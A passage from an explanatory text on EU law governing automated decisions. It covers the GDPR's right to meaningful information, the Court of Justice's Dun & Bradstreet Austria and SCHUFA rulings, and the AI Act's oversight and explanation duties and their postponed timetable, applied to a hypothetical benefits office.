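Nobody can apply any of these tests without records. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using formal models to work out the minimum that a system has to log. In this case, the minimum would include the time of the discharge, what the screen showed and when, and whether the officer called.

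### The right to information about automated decisions

European Union law places its duties on people and organisations, which avoids the question of whether machines can be responsible. From here on, we assume the benefits office is in an EU country.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under Article 15, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions and about their consequences.

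The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's credit inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The firm objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but a federal court found that the firm had not explained enough. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce that decision, CK went to a Vienna court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

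The judges ruled that:

- The firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- It may be enough to say how far different data would have led to a different result.
- A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule.

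The word "actually" brings the legal standard close to faithfulness, because a plausible account written afterwards would not meet it. CK could not have verified an explanation without help, but a regulator or court with access to the system could.

The third point describes an explanation that many claimants would find useful, such as "You would have qualified if you were 65." It works less well for a man who also lacks a contribution, because no single change would have altered his result.

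In a hybrid system, a claimant may lose this right to learn about the program's logic if an officer genuinely reviews each recommendation, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Claimants may therefore have less right to information when officers are careful than when they are careless. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the Court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it, so an office cannot escape the rules by having someone approve the output without reviewing it.

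### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses both the officer's position and this gap. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include programs that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits (Annex III).

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision, although Buddeberg's overseer needs time as much as training.

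Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide, points out that the right also covers decisions in which a person took part. It therefore helps the claimant whose case falls outside the GDPR rule because a careful officer was involved.

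Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The new law did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general date, so on paper claimants already have a right to an explanation.

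Article 86 may have little force yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Systems in use before that date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A claimant who asked for an explanation today could argue that Annex III plainly describes the office's program, and the office could reply that nothing is legally high-risk yet. Both readings are arguable, and a court may have to decide.

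The amending law also softened a duty that already applies. Employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Which requirements the law covers

| Requirement | What these laws cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and reliable communication | Accuracy of personal data; later, the accuracy of high-risk systems, which providers must declare | Sincerity, calibrated confidence in each message, and most of what officers tell claimants |
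| Reasons for beliefs and opinions | The logic of automated decisions; the main elements of decisions that use high-risk systems | Reasons for advice that leads to no significant decision |
| Explanation of actions by values | Nothing directly, though some users must assess risks to fundamental rights before they start using a system | Which value decided a particular case |

The law comes closest to the second requirement. It covers the program's part and, through Article 86, the officer's part, although the office has the duty to explain. National administrative law often also requires public authorities to give reasons for their decisions.

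These two laws treat reliable communication mainly as a property of products and data. A provider will have to declare how accurate its benefits software is, but an officer who tells a claimant that the money will "certainly" arrive by Friday breaks neither law.

The third requirement has the least support. Suppose the office delays a payment until the ward's record arrives. Under Article 86, it could explain that the program flagged a missing record and that an officer decided to wait. That would cover the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. The claimant would still not know that the office had put protecting public money ahead of her visit, or who had set that priority.
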